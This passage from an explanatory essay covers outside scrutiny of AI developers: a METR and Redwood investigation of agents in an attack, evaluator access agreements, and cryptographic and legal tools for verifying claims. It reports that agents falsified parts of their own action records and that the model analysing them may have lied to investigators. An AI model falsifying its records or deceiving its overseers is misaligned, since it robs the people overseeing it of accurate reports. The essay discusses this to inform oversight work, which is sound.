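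The investigators then sampled another 100 messages and found the author of 99. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, the chance of a result that good would have been about 4%. Their claim that the agents in the new set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages is therefore reasonable, as long as the search was accurate. Because some transcripts broke off early, the investigators estimated that a little over 90% of the activity was recorded.

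The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, so a report based on the planned two days would have missed this. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they show that an agent's record of its actions is not always reliable.

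OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice and for confirming with its own larger sample that the first data were incomplete. But it could also have declined to do either. On 3 August the investigators had offered to use the data they had if they could describe the limitations, and OpenAI initially accepted because collecting everything would take too long.

The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and locked away. They also had far too much material to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes, thought it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied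 to them.

#### What OpenAI redacted

The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The front of the report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

Many of the redactions look harmless. OpenAI considered part of one agent's name proprietary, so the report calls it PHASEONE[big]. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. Readers can still follow the argument, but they can't judge whether a paraphrase is fair.

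At least one redaction prevents readers from checking a number. The investigators estimated how much activity was missing because the agents' computers had reset. One calculation gave 7.5%, but they thought this was too high and preferred 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons. The main findings stand with either figure because both are small.

The gap about the research model matters more. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the model. That context would be useful to other developers who want to avoid the same behaviour and to a rival trying to build a similar model.

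#### The effect of wanting to be invited back

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators responded by correcting errors and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they say that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

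Few evaluators are this candid. Their footnote also shows that a company can influence a report without threatening anyone, because the evaluators already know what they could lose. They don't say which decisions this influence affected, but since they stand by the substance, it most likely affected wording and emphasis. Readers should therefore rely more on the report's counts and dates than on its praise for OpenAI, such as its remark that the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

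### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

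Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

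Neither reply fully contradicts the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial concerned only the full text. Reuters also saw a contract of a type that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry. How much they restrict evaluators depends on how the contract defines "confidential", since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

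### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's staff had started work inside the company and described three tiers of access for evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect it. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of AI models.

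The table's source for Anthropic's tiers is Reuters. Its sources for OpenAI are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI's post as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
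|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (includes SecureBio) | A narrow question, such as the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More internal information than tier 1 | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar rights to tier 2 |
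| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control; six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with checkpoints and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
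| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | A report it controls, subject to redactions and with no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some of what it learns; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

(*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

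Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. METR's staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories.

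The two accounts differ slightly on customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters says these are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic may remove them from METR's reports. Both may be true, but the difference matters to readers because METR can say whether withheld material affects its conclusions only if it has seen that material.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it looks more like a service to OpenAI than a fourth independent check on the company.

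The rules on interviews also differ. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but a company is unlikely to confirm that it ignored a warning. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

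Transluce's agreement has a different weakness. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also an internal research model, so the same rule would have kept the most important parts of METR and Redwood's report from the public. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but outsiders will have to trust it to do so.

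Transluce's terms are otherwise a good model. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes directly to the committee.

Anthropic's lowest tier has the most serious flaw, since a company that can block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a company commissions six reviews that turn out favourable and four that turn out critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reports, six of them favourable. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and SecureBio has already published one pilot review. Announcing every review when it starts would make missing reports easy to notice, as public registers do for medical trials.

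### Trade secrets and leverage

The companies do have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, the companies worry that embedded staff could take what they learn to a rival. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

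An organisation such as METR works with several competitors, and this matters more than the number of extra people involved. Reuters reports that the talks covered two precautions: having company employees observe the evaluators as they work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Applying the second rule to individuals seems fair. If it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single company and be less independent. Observers are harder to justify, because they would discourage employees from speaking frankly and show the company which problems the evaluators were pursuing. A log of the files the evaluators opened would protect secrets with less interference.

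METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also restricts METR's own staff, who may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. They can report that one company's model scored higher than another's, but only METR's official statements may make sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to achieving some ability. The rule is sensible because a casual denial can reveal a secret, but it often prevents the outsiders who know most about a company from correcting a false rumour about it.

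Critics are more worried about the companies' power over evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what assessors examine. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

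OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but Altman's promise was specific enough to check the agreements against, and the agreements fall short of it. A short pilot is better than nothing, but OpenAI could have defended it more easily by describing it as a first step towards the promise and setting a date for the rest.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison exaggerates METR's position, because a bank can't choose its inspector or end the inspection, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested the American agency that investigates plane crashes as a model instead, and said the law should require such investigations after serious incidents if companies won't accept them voluntarily.

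In September the evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It said that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions.

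These conditions are reasonable, and parts of the new agreements already meet some of them. METR controls its findings at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work. Timely publication also looks achievable, since METR and Redwood published ten days after their last visit, despite several rounds of redactions. Protection from retaliation is the hardest to guarantee, because a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason. A longer contract would help if it covered several reports and required the company to give a public reason for ending it early.

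### How to read a redacted report

A reader can learn a good deal about what is missing from a report, usually from its opening pages, footnotes and methods section.

1. **Who chose the question?** Compare the title with the stated scope. A report on how a model behaved may not cover whether the company was careful, and it's a mistake to read silence on that point as approval.
2. **Who chose the evidence?** The best reports state the rule for selecting records and estimate how complete they are. "The company gave us a representative sample" is much weaker, unless the evaluators could test it.
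3. **What did the evaluators request but not receive?** If the report doesn't say, look for an explanation of whether the agreement allowed them to.
4. **Which facts rest on the company's word?** Phrases such as "OpenAI stated" often mark claims that the evaluators did not verify. Check whether any important conclusion depends on them.
5. **What does the redaction statement cover?** METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, states that apart from the redactions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. This is a useful assurance from people who saw the removed passages. It doesn't cover material they never saw, or questions they weren't asking.
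6. **Does each gap have a label and a reason?** "We removed the number of resets because it is proprietary" lets a reader judge how much the gap matters. An unmarked cut does not.
7. **Would the conclusion survive the worst plausible answer?** Fill the gap with the least favourable value that fits the rest of the report. If the conclusion changes, treat it as unproven.
8. **Could the evaluators object in public?** If they could and did not, they probably found the redactions tolerable. If the contract forbade it, their silence means very little.
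9. **What else did the company change?** Comments on a draft can soften a report without removing a single fact. Look for a statement of what the evaluators changed and why.
10. **What do the evaluators still want from the company?** Payment is only one possibility. Evaluators who hope for a second visit, or for wider access next year, also have something to lose.
11. **Which reports never appeared?** Check the company's earlier announcements for reviews that it promised and the public never saw. If there are any, ask both the company and the evaluator what happened to them, because either may be free to answer when the other is not.

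## Proving a claim without revealing the secret

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluators who saw the rest, but cryptography lets anyone check some claims about a secret without seeing it. The tools differ greatly in the resources they need, and each proves something narrower than people tend to assume.

### Committing to a document now and revealing it later

A *hash function* turns any file into a short string of characters, the file's *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the hash begins ef537f25.

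A laboratory can therefore *commit* to a document without publishing it. Suppose the team with the dementia program wants to be able to prove later what error rates it had measured by today.

1. It writes "Detects 80%, wrongly flags 10%" in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or a public register.
3. Two years later it publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

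Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents. Two whole-number percentages allow only 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, which a laptop could hash in under a second. A 128-bit random number makes such guessing infeasible. The nuclear physicists of 1940 had to submit their papers to journals to establish the date of a discovery, whereas a hash can establish it without showing the paper to anyone.

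The same method works for a large collection. An evaluator with 1,024 private test questions can attach a random number to each and hash the results. The evaluator then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until only one is left, and publishes that last hash. To prove later that a retired question belonged to the original set, the evaluator reveals the question, its random number and ten other hashes.

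A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain date, but its contents may be wrong. The owner can also cheat by committing to ten different forecasts and later opening only the one that came true. If a register lists every commitment under its owner's name, readers can detect this by counting the unopened ones.

### Running a private test in a secure enclave

Evaluators want to hide their test questions from AI developers, who want to hide their models' weights from evaluators. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models were trained on leaked test data. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor encrypts the enclave's memory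 so that even the operating system cannot read it, and keeps a hash of the loaded software.

A test under the method that Trask and colleagues describe goes roughly as follows.

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts software that both sides trust.
2. The processor signs a hash of that software, using a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks that the hash is the one it expects. (This step is *remote attestation*.)
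3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. If some of the code is secret too, the enclave can confirm that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

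The arrangement is safe only if the chip's secrets stay secret and the cloud provider and chip manufacturer don't collude.

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's closed model on another's closed questions. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it on prompts from a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

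The paper gives no safety scores, so the trial's main finding is that the procedure works. The enclave slows computing by less than 5%, and legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand, which makes sense because an evaluator who sees only a score can't notice that the grading went wrong.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in the trial. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's software, because rewriting it to use only open components would have been too much work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm what was in it. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore still relied partly on Google to keep the prompts secret from Google. That is better than sending Google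 the prompts in plain text, but a trial on another company's cloud, with an independent body verifying the attestation, would be more convincing.

An earlier pilot in 2024, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, was safer but less informative. It tested GPT-2, whose weights had been public for years, on five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked much.

### Proving which model gave an answer

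A *zero-knowledge proof* shows a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI company could publish a commitment to its weights and then prove that the committed model produced a particular reply from the customer's prompt. The checker can verify this without the weights or a special chip.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company multiplies two small tables,

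A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the company claims [19 22; 43 51]. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them to get (17, 23). Multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143). The claimed product multiplied by 1 and 2 gives (63, 145), so the checker knows it is wrong without having multiplied A by B. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion steps and the check about three million. An unlucky choice can miss an error (here, any pair ending in zero), so real systems choose from an enormous range.

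In this simple version, the checker sees the weights. In zero-knowledge systems, the checker makes similar random checks on numbers the company has committed to and disguised, which is much more work for the company.

Until recently, proving a language model's output took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of one) from a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called such proofs infeasible for large models. But that November, Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg presented another fast system the same month in *Sable* (2026). The FlashProve figures in the table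 come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
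| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times, or about 90 times against faster standard software |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

According to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. An auditor could easily pay that, but proving every reply would be expensive for a company that answers millions of requests, so the company could prove a sample instead. If a proof costs 80 times as much as a reply, proving one reply in a thousand adds about 8% to the computing bill. The checker must choose the sample after the replies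 have gone out, because otherwise the company could use the advertised model only for the replies it expects to prove.

Sable does not hide the weights, which is a serious problem for a closed model because Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster spot check that takes about 12 milliseconds to verify, but each check reveals some of the weights.

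A greater difficulty is that both systems prove what a modified model did, because the proofs need exact whole numbers, while commercial services use decimal arithmetic with rounding that varies slightly between runs. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers examined 192 ordinarily generated replies, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A company would therefore have to serve the modified model to its customers or accept a looser check that proves less. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have solved this for ordinary commercial software, but Song is a single independent researcher whose main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument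 that the method hides secrets is unfinished.

Customers also need to look at what a proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request, though checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed. Customers must also get the commitment from someone they trust to identify the model, because a dishonest service could commit to a cheap model under an expensive model's name and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Anthropic tested FlashProve on weights that anyone can download, and has not announced any use of it in its commercial services.

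Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators have to rely on companies' own reports of how much they used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but that test used 512 tokens, while training a leading model involves trillions.

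### Machine-checked mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is unusual evidence because its value doesn't depend on where it came from. If a proof is written in Lean, the formal language OpenAI used for many of its mathematical results, a sceptic can check on their own computer that every step follows from earlier ones, without access to the model that found the proof.

The method can handle proofs that nobody would want to check by hand. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal Anthropic model took 11 days to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal language, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. People still have to check that the proof doesn't assume anything improper and, as with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, that the final statement is the intended one.

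In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Anthropic's model to formalise thirty pages of new cryptography for the company Succinct. He calls the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for peer review. Similarly, FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working programs all describe the same system. The fast checking program agreed with the Lean one on every test, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it always will.

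Publishing a machine-checked proof reveals the argument, so this method cannot keep a dangerous argument secret. A demonstration may be enough instead. If a team claimed to have a fast way of breaking codes based on prime numbers, a sceptic could multiply two large primes, send the team the product and ask for the primes. A correct answer would prove the team's ability without revealing its method, although the news that such a method exists would itself be an idea hazard.

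### What a valid result leaves open

An enclave will run a badly chosen test as correctly as a good one, and a signature on the result doesn't show whether the test was well chosen. If the questions are all in English, for example, a perfect score is little evidence of how the model behaves in Malay.

A score also doesn't show that customers are using the model that passed. Showing that takes a second proof. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes recording hashes of the weights and code during the test, so that users can later check that their replies come from the same model. Developers also have a reason to want this, because it could protect a model in use from tampering by insiders, as *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions. But Song lists the hidden prompt and the reasoning budget among the things that customers cannot verify, and a company could change either, or switch off a safety filter, without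 changing the weights. The recorded hashes should cover these settings too.

The hardest omission to detect is a test that the company ran but never mentioned. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. An enclave could have issued a valid certificate for each of the 27. Even if all the versions were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high by luck alone. A public log of every run, including abandoned ones, would reveal such omissions.

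A log covers only what happens on the logged machines. Scher suggests having an AI read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, which would keep the code private. The AI can't report on code it never receives, so Scher also lists whistleblowers, interviews and inspections as ways to find secret projects.

### Brain data and implant trials

Enclaves look like the most useful of these tools for brain data. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that evaluates medical AI on data that never leaves the hospital holding it. MedPerf has also tested encrypted medical-imaging models inside an enclave. Similarly, a hospital abroad could test the dementia program on its own patients' recordings without seeing the program's weights or showing the recordings to the developers.

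Even a score alone can reveal something about a patient. Suppose the program flags 12 of the 100 people the hospital tests, then 13 of 101 after one more person joins. Anyone who sees both results and knows who joined learns that the program flagged that person. The enclave should therefore refuse to report on groups that differ by only a few people. Encryption also doesn't replace consent, since a patient may object to the test however well the hospital protects her data.

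Commitments are cheap enough for implant trials to use now. A company could publish a hash of each participant's electrode readings every week, and a regulator could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the record. If Neuralink had done this, outsiders could eventually have established when it recorded that its first patient's implant had lost electrodes. An ordinary public register is better for the trial's plan and measures of success, because volunteers couldn't read them from a hash.

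Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a clinic's decoding software is the version the regulator approved. Decoding programs are usually far smaller than language models, so proofs about them should take much less computation, though probably still too much for an implant to run on its battery. Machine-checked proofs suit the software that controls stimulation. Engineers could prove that it never instructs the device to deliver more than a set current, but they would need medical evidence to show that this current is safe for brain tissue.

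All of these methods depend on honest measurements, so someone independent still has to examine the patient. If a technician leaves a failed electrode out of the file, the average will be wrong, but the hash will still match, the enclave will do the calculation correctly, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm the result.

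## What the law requires, and who may disclose

When a company leaves a failed electrode out of a file or doesn't disclose a bad test result, an employee is usually best placed to expose it. Whether she may do so depends on which laws make the information secret, which require the company to report it, and which protect her if she reports it herself. In the United States, these laws developed separately and are poorly coordinated. An employee who warns the public about a dangerous product can lose her job, even though a scientist can often legally publish a dangerous idea.

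### Contracts and trade secrets

Most secrecy in AI and neurotechnology comes from private agreements, not government orders. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and trade-secret law lets a company sue people who steal valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to protect. Some unauthorised replication is legal, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering as theft. A rival may therefore use an unpatented training method that it rediscovers, though the inventor can sue if the rival bribes an engineer for it. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is less clear-cut because the other model's owner sold those answers, though using them this way usually breaches its terms of service.

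All of this applies whether or not the secret is dangerous. The same contract can cover instructions for an attack and an embarrassing trial result, so a company doesn't need a safety reason to keep either one secret.

### Nuclear and patent secrecy

Government information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear-weapon information is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines *Restricted Data* as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy. Such data are secret from the moment they exist until the government releases them, a rule lawyers call "born secret". The government interprets this rule as binding even private citizens who work out such data without ever seeing a government document.

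The rule deals with findings that are dangerous before any official has reviewed them. Its drawback is that people can hold a state secret without knowing it, as Louis Turner would have with his 1940 paper had it applied then.

Patent law has a milder version in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation for losses caused by the order, but one who breaks it risks losing the patent and going to prison for up to two years. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, most on inventions that the government paid for or had an interest in.

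Some independent researchers have received secrecy orders. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew it within months after his university protested publicly. Only people who apply for patents can receive these orders. An AI company that keeps its training method as a trade secret never has to show it to a patent examiner.

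### The Progressive case

The main court test of nuclear secrecy came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy did more to shield officials from debate than to protect the public from bombs. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent his draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and asked a court to stop publication.

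An order like this, which blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards, is called a *prior restraint*, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judge Robert Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test, and in March he banned publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a weapon sooner. He also feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

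The ban lasted six months. Other people followed the same public clues, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court never ruled on whether the ban, or the "born secret" rule behind it, was constitutional.

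Both sides can cite this case. The judge did stop publication, so the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, is not an absolute barrier to such bans. But the ban failed because it bound only one of the people who could work out the answer, the same objection Joliot had raised forty years earlier. Secrecy also made the government's case harder to check and challenge, because the magazine's editor could not read some of the evidence.

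### Proposals to classify or review AI research

Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI. Under the scheme they examine, federal agencies could classify sensitive AI research, including work by private companies and universities, and researchers could publish their findings only after the government had declassified them. They expect a court to treat this restriction as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show that misaligned AI is a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Academic research would probably get the strongest protection, and commercial research somewhat less.

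Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects an algorithm that one scientist explains to another, but probably not model weights, which instruct a computer. In the best-known case on software, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules in the 1990s that required an export licence before he could publish an encryption program (the Dutch government later required an export licence for one of the H5N1 papers). A federal court agreed in 1996 that he was engaged in speech, but Mark and Scher point out that the litigation left no binding precedent.

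If Mark and Scher are right, American law can restrict weights, which companies can already lock up, more easily than ideas, which people take with them when they leave. Licensing model releases therefore looks more practical than licensing the publication of papers. Mark and Scher also think licensing is legally safer, if Congress passes a law giving an agency the power to do it. They worry that it would be slow, because agencies make rules much more slowly than companies make models.

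The nuclear comparison also overstates how well secrecy would work for AI. Mark and Scher note that no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon, but they accept that nuclear secrecy may have worked indirectly. A bomb-maker needs plutonium as well as a design, whereas many AI methods can be tested with only a few chips, so secrecy would have to provide more of the protection.

Scher considers a stricter international agreement to halt work on superintelligent AI. The draft agreement he works from divides sensitive research into a banned category and a controlled one, which researchers may pursue under supervision. He suggests that researchers doing controlled work register their plans beforehand and submit their papers for review before publication. He deliberately leaves open which research would fall into each category. He guesses informally that making the banned research a crime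 would reduce effort on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

That guess is speculative, as he says, but if fear of prosecution deters people that well, it will also deter some whose work is close to the legal limit. A researcher who wants to repeat a safety experiment may drop it if she can't tell whether the method is controlled. Any review law should therefore set a deadline for reviewers, let authors appeal, and exempt work that only tests whether a published claim is true, unless it needs a dangerous new method.

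Governments have an easier legal route: they can make review before publication a condition of access. In 1980 the US Supreme Court enforced a contract in which Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it. A government could ask for the same promise from researchers who use its secret data or its computers. The promise would not bind a rival laboratory that never signed it, so it would protect the secrets a government shares but not stop others from rediscovering them.

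### What developers must report

In September 2025 California became the first American state to pass a law, SB 53, on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is much the same and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail.

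| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety framework and model reports | Safety framework and model reports | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Who gets the confidential reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
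| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| What companies may keep from the public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Largely the same | Most technical documents, which go to regulators in confidence; under the code, sensitive parts of the summaries |

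Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315, so a company operating nationwide has to compare the definitions in several state texts. A single federal standard could simplify this. California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of SB 53 if that rule is about as strict or stricter (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

California has a good rule on redactions. A company that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. A regulator can then compare the two versions. Most readers will never see the full version, but a company has a reason to redact honestly if it knows someone might see it.

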